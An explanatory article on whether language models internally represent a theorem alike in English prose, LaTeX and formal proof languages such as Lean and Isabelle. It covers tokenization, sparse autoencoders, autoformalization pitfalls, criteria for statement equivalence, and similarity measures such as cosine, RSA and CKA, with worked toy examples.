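# Whether language models represent a theorem the same way in English prose, LaTeX and formal proof languages

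## What does a language model hold inside when it reads a theorem?

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has a proof. Mathematicians write theorems in ordinary English, in LaTeX (the typesetting notation of research papers, in which `n^2` prints as $n^2$), or in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, where every symbol has a fixed meaning and a computer can check each step of a proof. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write all three and translate between them.

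A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes many intermediate numbers to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. When the model reads the same theorem in English and in Lean, those numbers might represent its meaning in one common form, or in one form for prose and another for code, and the model could translate well in either case.

### One theorem in four notations

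A standard step in the proof that √2 is irrational makes a convenient example. In English it reads: "If the square of a natural number n is even, then n is even." A paper might put it in LaTeX like this:

```
\forall n \in \mathbb{N},\; 2 \mid n^2 \implies 2 \mid n
```

In print this becomes $\forall n \in \mathbb{N},\; 2 \mid n^2 \implies 2 \mid n$, or "for every natural number n, if 2 divides n squared, then 2 divides n". In Lean 4, the current generation of the Lean language, the statement fits on one line:

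```
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n
```

And in Isabelle:

```
lemma even_of_even_sq:
  fixes n :: nat
  assumes "even (n^2)"
  shows "even n"
```

The Lean line has four parts after the opening keyword. `even_of_even_sq` is an arbitrary name that later proofs can use to refer to the result. `(n : ℕ)` introduces the variable and, after the colon, gives its type, the kind of object it is, which here is a natural number. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) explains that every term in Lean has one type, with examples such as 3 : ℕ and π : ℝ. Lean rejects an expression like "3 ∈ π" because the types do not fit. The hypothesis, `(h : Even (n ^ 2))`, has the same form as the variable because Lean also treats a proposition as a type, and `h` stands for a proof of that proposition. The conclusion, `Even n`, comes after the last colon. The line has no word for "if"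 or "then"; the order of the parts expresses the implication. Isabelle's keywords `fixes`, `assumes` and `shows` are closer to how a person would state the theorem.

`Even` comes from Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of definitions and theorems. Mathlib defines a number *a* as even if *a* = *r* + *r* for some *r*. The LaTeX version uses divisibility by 2, and the English version does not define the term.

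The wording varies even within Lean. Richard (2025), in *Feedback on proof of `Irrational √2`*, posted the same fact to a Lean forum under the name `sq_even_even`, with the variable `m` in curly braces, which mark it as an argument for Lean to infer. The fact is also an exercise in a Lean tutorial, as Kamen-Rubio's (2020) forum thread *a^2 is even -> a is even* shows. So the theorem has probably appeared many times in a model's training data, in more than one notation. It is useful for explaining things but a poor test of a model, which may have memorised it.

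### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that reads a formal language and checks proofs written in it. Leonardo de Moura launched the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Isabelle is an older proof assistant with different foundations. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists Lean under dependent type theory and Isabelle/HOL, the usual form of Isabelle, under classical higher-order logic.

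The Lean line above only states the theorem. A proof follows the sign `:=`, and with Mathlib at hand it can be very short:

```
  := (Nat.even_pow' two_ne_zero).mp h
```

`Nat.even_pow'` is a more general theorem. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Nat.Even* describes it in words: for natural numbers m and n with n ≠ 0, mⁿ is even if and only if m is even. The theorem excludes n = 0 because m⁰ is 1, which is odd. `two_ne_zero` proves that 2 is not 0, `.mp` takes the left-to-right direction of the "if and only if", and applying that direction to `h` proves `Even n`.

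Lean checks this proof with its kernel, a small program that, according to the Lean reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". Most people write tactics, short commands that build the proof term for them, instead of writing the term by hand. The kernel checks whatever a tactic builds, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's type checking, explains that the kernel is kept small so that people can verify a finished proof without trusting the rest of the system.

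The kernel cannot check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. If someone mistypes the conclusion as `Even (n * 2)`, the theorem is true but useless, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. The manual's page on validating proofs therefore distinguishes whether a Lean theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

That second question makes automatic translation hard. Autoformalization is translation by a computer system, nowadays a language model, from informal mathematics into a formal language. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) define it as producing a valid expression in the formal language that is equivalent to the input under a given criterion, *E*. Because informal language is ambiguous, nobody can compute *E* directly, so they add a computable substitute, *V*. Jiang and colleagues describe the task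 as specification and "not merely a change of notation", because the translator has to supply what the source leaves out. Even for the running example, it must settle that n ranges over the natural numbers and choose Mathlib's `Even`. *TheoremBench* (2026) similarly identifies a central difficulty in the fact that Lean, Isabelle and similar systems require exact types and exact references to library entries, which informal notation does not provide. The reverse task, translating from a formal language into English or LaTeX, is called informalization.

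### How a tokenizer cuts the four versions

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The most common way to build the list is byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats until the list is long enough, perhaps 200,000 entries. This gives frequent strings their own tokens and leaves rare ones split into several.

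Ordinary prose is far more common than mathematical notation, so tokenizers split it into longer pieces. Di Nicco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) counted tokens in several collections of text in *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding*. An average encyclopedia passage of 815 characters took 164 tokens, or about five characters per token, while an average LaTeX formula of 145 characters took 69, or about two characters per token. SuperBPE, a newer tokenizer that can join whole phrases into single tokens, still split the fraction command `\frac` in two.

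Lean's special symbols add another difficulty. Most current tokenizers work on bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a character takes between one and four of them. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows real tokenizers splitting characters, so that a token can hold only part of one. The symbol ℕ takes three bytes, and a tokenizer with no entry for it will split it into two or three tokens. To avoid this problem, *LeanDojo* (2023), an early open system for proving theorems in Lean, uses a model that reads raw bytes.

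Tokenizers differ in exactly where they cut text, but one might cut the last part of the running example, "n is even", like this.

| Notation | Text | A plausible cut |
|---|---|---|
| English | then n is even | ␣then · ␣n · ␣is · ␣even |
| LaTeX | `2 \mid n` | 2 · ␣\ · mid · ␣n |
| Lean | `: Even n` | ␣: · ␣Even · ␣n |
| Isabelle | `shows "even n"` | ␣shows · ␣" · even · ␣n · " |

The mark ␣ is a space, which tokenizers usually attach to the word after it. "␣even", "␣Even" and "even" are three separate vocabulary entries with unrelated numbers, and the LaTeX version contains none of them. Nothing in the input connects "2 \mid" with "Even", so if the model treats them alike, it learned to do so in training. But the LaTeX, Lean and Isabelle versions all contain `n`, `^` and `2`, and a model can produce similar internal values for similar-looking strings without representing what they mean.

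Some evidence suggests that how a tokenizer splits text affects what a model learns. *TokEval* (2026) compares 20 tokenizers, each with a model trained from scratch on mathematics and code. Models tended to do better on a benchmark of short Python tasks when their tokenizers gave operators such as `^` their own token. The correlation was 0.52 when this separation was measured on prose and 0.28 when it was measured on mathematics. With 20 tokenizers, the lower figure is hard to distinguish from chance.

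### Layers and the residual stream

Inside the model, each token number becomes a vector, a list of numbers whose values come from training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at `n` can take up something from the vector at `mid`. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

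$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In models that generate text, a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

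When a language model reads a theorem, it computes a vector for each token after each layer. The small test models that Di Nicco and colleagues trained have 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a 12-token statement produces 12 × 16 × 2,048 = 393,216 numbers in the residual stream alone. The models that people use daily are much bigger.

In a toy model with two layers and vectors of four numbers, the last token of the LaTeX version, `n`, might start with the vector (0, 0.5, 0, −0.3), which reflects only that the token is the letter n. In the first layer, attention uses information from the preceding "2 \mid" to add (0.3, 0, 0.4, 0). The second layer adds (0.9, 0, 1.2, 0), so the residual stream at `n` becomes (1.2, 0.5, 1.6, −0.3). The Lean version also ends in `n`, but after `Even`, and one can ask whether the model arrives at a similar vector there.

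### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually assume that a model represents a recognisable property as a direction, called a feature, which is a particular mixture of the numbers in an activation. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In the toy model, none of the four numbers means anything on its own, but suppose the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) represents "evenness". Its strength is found by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 0 for the starting vector, 0.5 for the sum after the first layer and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0 for the final sum, so the model has added evenness at a token that started with none.

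In a real model nobody hands the researcher the list of directions. There also seem to be many more features than numbers in the vector, so the features overlap and one cannot read them off one number at a time. The sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for pulling them apart. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out,

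$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here *x* is the activation and *f(x)* the list of feature strengths. The function σ may simply set negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the activation rebuilt from those directions. The dictionary is larger than the activation by an expansion factor: with a factor of 16, activations of 2,048 numbers get 32,768 features. Training adjusts the weights to make two things small at once,

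$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

the error of the rebuilt activation and the total strength of all features. The second term is what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes as a sparsity penalty. It pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. In the toy example the autoencoder might return "evenness 2.0, letter-n 0.5, everything else 0", with (0, 1, 0, 0) as the direction for letter-n. Adding these up gives (1.2, 0.5, 1.6, 0). The −0.3 in the last place is lost, and real autoencoders lose something too.

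*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the form such results take. In the prompt "One deer", a feature labelled S has strength 1.34 at the token "deer" in the output of the third layer's MLP. "Deer" looks the same in the singular and the plural, so if S marks the singular, the information must have come from "One".

Researchers assign labels like S. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), they find them by collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, or by pushing activations along the feature's direction and watching the output. The first method can leave a feature's meaning ambiguous. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports that feature 15968 responds to "matrix", "rows", "theta", "(x" and digits, and calls it a structured-mathematics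 feature. Because the list mixes mathematical words with fragments of notation, it alone cannot show whether the feature tracks a text's subject or its typographical look. That distinction is central to comparing how a model represents a theorem in different notations.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two autoencoders trained on the same data are likely to learn different dictionaries of features. They also prove that a stable dictionary would not be enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well while switching on different features for the same input. So if one autoencoder shows a single evenness feature for LaTeX and Lean, and another splits it by notation, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the language model. Nelson and colleagues propose a more stable variant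 that reduces the problem.

### Where training text mixes the notations

A model can learn that "is even", `2 \mid` and `Even` are related only if its training text connects them, and plenty of text does. Mathematical papers put LaTeX inside English sentences on nearly every line. Lean files contain English comments, such as the one in Mathlib directly above the general theorem on even powers, which explains that mⁿ is even if and only if m is even and n is positive. LeanSearch shows that code and comment on one page with a gloss in English and LaTeX. The page *Gaps in the rational numbers* is part of a Lean companion that the mathematician Terence Tao is writing to his own analysis textbook, and its code stays close to the book even where more idiomatic Lean was available. Some datasets, such as *Herald* (2024), consist entirely of Lean code paired with natural-language descriptions.

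The mathematics training collection that Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) assembled and describe in *ProofNet* contains 4.9 billion tokens of papers and 59 million tokens from formal libraries, a ratio of about 83 to 1. A model trained on this mix has many more chances to learn how English corresponds to LaTeX than how either corresponds to Lean.

Training rewards better prediction of the next token, not shared meaning as such. When an English comment precedes a Lean theorem, a model that connects the two will predict the code better, but training gives the same reward to any internal arrangement that makes the connection.

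### Two explanations for a correct translation

A model that correctly translates the English sentence into the Lean line might do so in different ways. The sentence may produce features for evenness, squaring and implication that serve every notation, and the model may write the Lean from those. Or the model may have learned pairings between strings: "a natural number n" goes with `(n : ℕ)`, "the square of n" with `n ^ 2`, "is even" with `Even`, and whatever follows "if" goes into brackets before the last colon. Such pairings are enough for a theorem this simple. They are harder to use for more complex statements, because the English and Lean often don't match word for word. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links stretches of English to Lean code and has to allow one link to cover several separate places in the code. But a large model can learn very intricate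 pairings, and it could also mix the two methods, with shared features for common ideas like evenness and separate ones for ideas it has rarely seen in Lean.

Scores on translation tasks have not settled what a language model holds inside when it reads a theorem. In 2023 Azerbayev and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on undergraduate theorems. It correctly translated 13.4% of them into Lean and 62.3% from Lean into English. They took the gap as a sign that the model had a strong grasp of what formal mathematics means and mainly had trouble writing valid Lean. That may be right, but Lean is also much stricter than English. A sentence pieced together from learned phrases can pass as a correct English translation, while one wrong library name makes a Lean statement invalid. They add that roughly half of the model's valid Lean statements were correct, which shows that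 it did more than produce well-formed code but not how it did so.

More recent systems leave a similar ambiguity. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made local changes to informal proofs and found that seven translation models mostly did not carry the changes over into Lean. This could happen if a model matches familiar-looking proofs to familiar formal ones. It might also happen if a model represents the argument well but repairs the altered step, because it learned in training to output proofs that pass Lean's checker. The translations look the same either way, so researchers have turned to the models' activations, which they study with probes, activation patching and measures of similarity.

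## Are the prose, LaTeX and Lean versions really the same statement?

Asking whether a model represents a theorem the same way in every notation assumes that all the versions state the same theorem. This is close to true for the running example, because a short theorem in Mathlib connects the LaTeX version's divisibility by 2 with Lean's `Even`. In much of mathematics the match is looser, because writing a statement in Lean requires specifying details that English leaves to the reader, and different people specify them differently. Mensfelt and colleagues' account of autoformalization allows one informal expression to have several distinct formalizations, and two informal expressions to share one. So if a model's activations differ between a sentence and its Lean version, the cause may be the notation or a difference in meaning.

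### Subtraction and division

Few readers of a paper would stop at the equation $a - b + b = a$ to ask what kind of numbers a and b are. Lean needs to know. Here are two ways to tell it, using the keyword `example`, which introduces a statement without a name:

```
example (a b : ℤ) : a - b + b = a
example (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
```

The lines differ by one character, but the first, about integers, is true and the second, about natural numbers, is false. Subtraction on ℕ in Lean returns 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, and the Lean reference manual gives 8 - 20 = 0 as an example. With a = 2 and b = 3, the difference is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. In general, the left side equals the larger of a and b.

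The English sentence "for all natural numbers a and b, a minus b plus b equals a" is still true. In ordinary mathematics, 2 − 3 is −1, which is not a natural number, but adding 3 gives 2. A word-for-word translation therefore turns a true sentence into a false Lean statement. A faithful translation does the subtraction in the integers. Adding the hypothesis `(h : b ≤ a)` also makes the statement true, but narrower.

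Division raises a similar problem. According to mathlib's *Groups with an adjoined zero element*, the library usually extends the inverse function to zero by setting 0⁻¹ = 0, which makes x/0 equal to 0. Isabelle/HOL has the same convention. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, explains that it frees many laws from side conditions. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds for every z, though x/x = 1 still needs x ≠ 0. He also points out that the convention doesn't harm the rest of mathematics, since it only gives division a slightly unusual definition and doesn't affect theorems that don't mention division. But some sentences change meaning when copied literally into Lean. "1/x is never zero" is true in a textbook, where x = 0 is implicitly excluded, but false in Lean, where x = 0 is a counterexample.

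### What else prose leaves open

Some symbols have several meanings. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) gives the example of |x|, which is the absolute value if x is a real number and the number of elements if x is a set. LaTeX records only the vertical bars, and the reader has to work out which meaning applies, so it can be as ambiguous as prose.

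Words can be ambiguous too, even when their meaning seems obvious. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, consider the phrase "f is a constant function". One formal version requires all values of f to be equal, and another requires some value c that f always takes. The two differ only when f is a function from the empty set to the empty set. The first version then holds because f has no values that could differ, but the second fails because the empty set has no element c. A mathematician would rarely care about this case, but the two Lean statements are different, and proving the second from the first takes an extra assumption.

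English can also leave the order of quantifiers ambiguous. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam", which most naturally means that each student passed at least one exam, possibly a different one each time. It can also mean that there was one exam that everybody passed. A formal language puts "for every student" and "there is an exam" in a definite order, which determines the reading. In analysis, the same difference in order distinguishes continuity from uniform continuity.

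Hypotheses often go unstated because experts take them for granted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open problems. The collection includes Erdős Problem 978, which originally asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides f(n). Attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions. If some prime power p^(k−2) divides f(n) for every n, the answer is trivially no, so the revised problem rules that case out.

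Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not match their sources. At least 83% of the errors arose in translating informal statements that were accurate and explicit, so vague prose was not the main source of errors. The 83% figure may be too high, because errors that come from unstated assumptions are harder to fix for a Lean expert who doesn't know the field.

Translation errors can be easy to overlook. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) repaired about 35 translation errors in two collections of competition problems. Contestants at the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad had to find all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. The Lean version of the problem only required a proof that every solution lies in a certain interval, not that every number in the interval is a solution. Before the repairs, sixteen of the statements left out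 whether a maximum or minimum is reached.

Translation can lose much more of the meaning where Lean's libraries cover little of the subject. Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026), in *FormalScience*, built Lean versions of 200 university physics problems, all of which compile. In one, the code replaced a quantum state, which is a vector, with a single complex number z, so the statement Lean verified was essentially that z times its conjugate is |z|². Meadows and colleagues found this kind of simplification in more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics problems.

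### How research projects depart from their sources

Some differences between a Lean formalization and its source are deliberate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, looked for such differences in 832 public Lean projects that formalize research mathematics. They excluded projects with problems such as incomplete code or incorrect formalizations, which left 171. In these they recorded 1,160 places where the Lean differs from its source. Each record includes the informal passage, the Lean code, one or more of 17 labels, and a note on what changed and why.

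They turned the records into 4,076 exercises for language models, with 3,431 for training and 645 from separate projects for testing. Each exercise asks for a definition, a theorem statement or a proof. There are more exercises than differences because one record can cover several pieces of code, and a theorem usually appears twice, once for its statement and once for its proof.

The most common label, used 319 times, marks proofs that are more detailed in Lean. Another 175 labels mark a different proof strategy. These differences don't change the theorem, but 185 records, or 16%, have a label for a changed statement. There are also 97 labels for changed hypotheses, 83 for changed definitions or interfaces, and 58 for changed scope. In 53 cases, the Lean version corrects the source. Because Khaitan and colleagues recorded only departures, the counts don't show how often a typical theorem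 changes in translation.

One of the projects formalizes a paper that defines the natural numbers as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the project had to prove that a certain quantity is at least 1, which follows immediately from the paper's definition.

Khaitan and colleagues then tested whether training on these examples helps a model write Lean inside a real project. They adapted the open model Qwen3.8-27B in several ways. A proof counts as complete if it compiles. A statement is in "gold agreement" if it compiles and a second language model judges it the same as the project's own statement, ignoring differences in names, the order of hypotheses and the unfolding of definitions. The second model also judges separately whether the statement matches the informal passage.

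| Training | Complete proofs | Gold agreement | Agreement with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| Naming the difference, 920 examples | 14.4% | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| Writing the Lean, 920 examples | 17.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| Writing the Lean, 3,256 examples | 20.4% | 39.2% | 35.6% |

Both of the main gains, from 11% to 20% of proofs and from 30% to 39% of statements, come from training on the Lean. The model trained to name the kind of difference was trained without any Lean, and its small improvements are within the range of chance. On new projects, it named the difference no better than always guessing the most common label would, so its results are weak evidence that knowing the kind of difference is useless. When Khaitan and colleagues supplied the true labels, gold agreement on statements rose by 1 to 8 points for six of seven models and did not change for the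 seventh, but the labels had no consistent effect on proofs.

The researchers did not train a model on ordinary code from the same projects, so it is unclear whether the departures themselves matter. Practice with any research-level Lean might have produced much of the gain.

The trained model got better at choosing the version used in the project, but its agreement with the paper's informal passage did not improve. In one test exercise, the passage mentions only "elementary log-factorial bounds". The untrained model wrote that n! ≤ nⁿ for every natural number n. The project's lemma covers only even numbers, (2k)! ≤ (2k)^(2k) with k at least 1. Both are reasonable formal versions of the passage, but they are different theorems. An experiment that compares a model's activations for a passage and its Lean version would compare a different pair of statements depending on which theorem it used.

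### Three relations of sameness

"The same statement" can mean at least three things. Two versions correspond word for word if their parts match one to one. They have the same meaning under stated conventions if someone who knows how operations such as subtraction and division work in each notation would agree that they make the same claim. They are logically equivalent if each can be proved from the other using the axioms.

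| Pair of statements | Word for word | Same meaning | Logically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evenness theorem in Lean, with n or with m | yes, after renaming | yes | yes |
| The evenness theorem with `2 \mid n` in LaTeX or `Even n` in Lean | no | yes | yes |
| a − b + b = a in Lean, for ℤ or for ℕ | yes, except the type | no | no |
| "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" | no | no | yes |

The last row looks odd but follows from the definition. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to show the problem with logical equivalence. One can prove that √2 is irrational from the assumption that 5 is prime by ignoring the assumption and giving the usual proof about √2. The other direction works the same way, as does any other pair of theorems, so all theorems are logically equivalent. Yu and colleagues offer a more extreme pair, 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem,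 both of which now have proofs in Lean. If logical equivalence were the standard, an ideal model would represent every theorem identically.

This also causes problems in practice. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a program that compares two Lean statements by trying to prove each from the other. It limits how the prover may use the library, because otherwise unrelated theorems would count as equivalent. But when Yu and colleagues gave BEq+ 50 pairs of unrelated true statements, it still accepted at least 94% of them as equivalent. On a larger set of 2,236 pairs that human annotators had labelled different, its wrong acceptances rose from 2 to 16 when it used a stronger prover.

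Word-for-word correspondence is too strict, because it rules out the LaTeX and Lean versions of the evenness theorem. The third criterion, sameness of meaning, is the hardest to define. Yu and colleagues require two statements to have equivalent hypotheses and equivalent conclusions under a single matching of variables. Li and colleagues require a chain of permitted steps from each statement to the other, such as logical rearrangement or rewriting with an equation from the library. Both definitions accept `Even n` in place of "2 divides n". The definitions give different results for "if n is odd, then n² is odd", the contrapositive of the running example and the form in which textbooks usually prove it. It counts as the same statement under Li and colleagues' definition, because taking the contrapositive is a logical rearrangement, but not under Yu and colleagues' definition, because its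 hypothesis, "n is odd", is not equivalent to the original hypothesis, "n² is even".

Human judgement doesn't settle such cases either. Yu and colleagues re-examined 1,127 pairs of Lean statements that an existing benchmark labels equivalent, and decided that for 340 of them (30%), no single English sentence could faithfully describe both statements. One such pair states that 8 divides n² − 1 for odd n, once for natural numbers and once for integers. Researchers testing for shared representations therefore have to state which conventions they use, and ideally keep to pairs on which reasonable definitions agree.

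### Translations and near-misses

A good representation should place translations of a theorem close together, whatever their notation. It should also separate statements that look almost identical but differ in meaning. Without this second requirement, a model that gave every theorem the same vector would pass.

Near-misses are hard for systems that judge translations by reading them. Yu and colleagues made 50 by changing small details of Lean statements, for instance replacing `Group` with `CommGroup`, which restricts a theorem to groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. LeanScorer, which uses a language model to compare an informal statement with Lean code part by part, accepted 42% of the altered versions. This result concerns a model's verdicts, not its activations, but activations could have the same weakness because most of the text in a near-miss is unchanged. In the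 subtraction example, the model's representation of the Lean line with ℤ should be closer to that of the English sentence about integers than to that of the Lean line with ℕ, even though the two Lean lines differ by only one character.

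## What would count as one internal representation, and how is it measured?

To test whether a model represents a theorem the same way in English and in Lean, we need a definition of "the same" that applies to activation vectors. Two activations can be similar because both texts contain `n ^ 2`, and they can also carry the same information while looking quite different. Researchers use several definitions, and a model can meet one without meeting the others.

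### Four grades of sharing

The definitions fall into four grades, from weak to strong:

1. Nearness: the activations for a theorem's English and Lean versions lie closer together than those for unrelated theorems.
2. Probe transfer: a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, learns from English statements only and then also works on Lean.
3. Common features: the same sparse autoencoder features respond to both versions.
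4. Interchangeability: when researchers insert activations from the English version into a run on the Lean version, the model carries on correctly in Lean.

The grades are ordered by how much a positive result would establish, but a model can fail a weaker grade and pass a stronger one. For example, if a model stores a theorem's meaning in ten directions and uses thousands of others for notation, translations of the same theorem will lie far apart, but a probe trained on one notation may still work on another.

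Interchangeability is the strongest grade because it tests whether the model can use the information. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had models evaluate nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. A probe could read an intermediate result from the activations long after the model had computed it, but a geometric measure of how cleanly the activations separated "true" from "false" peaked just before the model wrote the result, fell, and rose again when a later step needed it. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but the model may not be using it at that point. Likewise, the components that respond most alike to two notations are not necessarily the ones that produce the answer.

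### Four hypotheses and their predictions

Under the shared-space hypothesis, the early layers turn every notation into a common form, the middle layers work on that form, and the last layers turn it back into text. Under the pivot hypothesis, the common form is the notation that dominated the model's training, usually English, so the model converts Lean or LaTeX into that notation and later converts the result back. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) combine the two ideas by proposing a shared space that lies especially close to the words of the model's dominant language.

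Alternatively, notation may organise most of the space, with only a small part serving every notation. Yuan and Su (2026) argue for this arrangement in *Beyond Language*, where they extract a ten-dimensional part shared by prose, mathematical notation and Python from activations with 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions. Each notation could instead have separate representations, with learned translations between them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) consider the equivalent for human languages in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. A model that always stored a concept together with its language would need a separate translation step for every pair of languages.

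For English and Lean, the hypotheses predict roughly the following.

| Hypothesis | Nearness | Probe transfer | Common features | Interchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared space | Translations are closer than any unrelated pair | Works in both directions | Nearly all features for meaning | Works for whole activations in the middle layers |
| Pivot through English | Lean moves towards English in the middle layers | Works after the model has converted the Lean | Features for English words respond to Lean | Works after conversion; damaging English features also harms Lean, but not the reverse |
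| Small shared part | Translations are slightly closer than unrelated pairs, but notation matters more | Works if the probe finds the shared directions | A few | Works for the shared directions, fails for whole activations |
| Separate representations | Translations are no closer than unrelated pairs | Near chance | Hardly any | Fails unless a learned map first converts the activations |

Whether two representations count as near depends on what they are compared with. Wu and colleagues require a sentence to be more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other language. A model whose representations of the two languages share only a small part would also pass that test. A stricter test requires a theorem to be more similar to its translation than to an unrelated theorem in the same notation. If the Lean version of the evenness theorem is closer to Fermat's Last Theorem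 in Lean than to its own English translation, notation affects similarity more than meaning does.

Wu and colleagues look for a pivot with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer. If a Chinese sentence produces activations that already favour the English word for what comes next, the model may be working in English. But a shared space could produce the same result if it formed around mostly English text and so lies closest to English words. In Lean, Mathlib's names are also largely English. A middle-layer preference for "even" would therefore reveal little when the model reads `Even n`, but it would reveal more when the model reads `2 \mid n`.

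There is a theoretical argument for some sharing. The layers of a model read the residual stream partly by multiplying it with fixed matrices. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that if one such readout recovers a feature in every context, the part of the activation that carries the feature lies in the same subspace, or set of directions, in every context. In the simplest case, the activation in context *c* is

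$$h(c) = \alpha(c)\,d + \eta(c),$$

where *d* is the feature's direction, α(*c*) its strength, and η(*c*) everything else. For evenness, *d* would be the same for "n is even" and `Even n`. However, the proof starts from a single readout that works everywhere. A model could read evenness through one readout in English and another in Lean, and the theorem would then hold for each notation separately. The argument explains why shared directions would be useful, but only experiments can show whether a model has them.

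### Cosine similarity, RSA and CKA

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole collections of activations instead of single pairs. A toy model whose activations have only two numbers shows how the three measures differ.

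| Theorem | English | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A: if n² is even, then n is even | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B: if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| C: there are infinitely many primes | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

For theorem A, the cosine similarity between English and Lean is (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 0, and it is also 0 for B and C. Within English, A and B have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. By this measure, theorem A in English is much closer to theorem B in English than to its own Lean translation.

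RSA lists the distances between all pairs of theorems in each notation and correlates the two lists, usually by rank. In English the distances are 1 for A and B, √10 for A and C, and √13 for B and C. The distances are the same in Lean, so the RSA score is 1.

For linear CKA, let *X* hold the English activations and *Y* the Lean ones, with one theorem per row, after subtracting each column's average (here already 0). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula as

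$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where the F norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 6\\ -2 & 3\end{pmatrix},$$

whose squared entries add up to 58. The two norms in the denominator are both √58, so CKA is 58/58 = 1.

The Lean vectors in this example are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees. RSA and CKA ignore rotation, so they give perfect scores even though the cosine similarity between matching vectors is zero. The model arranges the theorems in the same pattern in both notations but in different places. Separate representations joined by a learned translation could produce the same result, with the rotation as the translation, so a high RSA or CKA score cannot establish a shared space. Yuan and Su avoid this problem by applying RSA to all notations at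 once. They put the distances between all statements into one table and correlate it with an ideal table, in which versions of the same concept have distance 0 and all other pairs have distance 1. Rotating one notation's vectors away from the others would lower this correlation.

### Inflated scores

Swapping A and B on the Lean side of the toy example lowers RSA to 0.5 but CKA only to 55/58, or about 0.95, because A and B are close together and C is far from both. So raw CKA can be 0.95 even when two theorems about divisibility are swapped.

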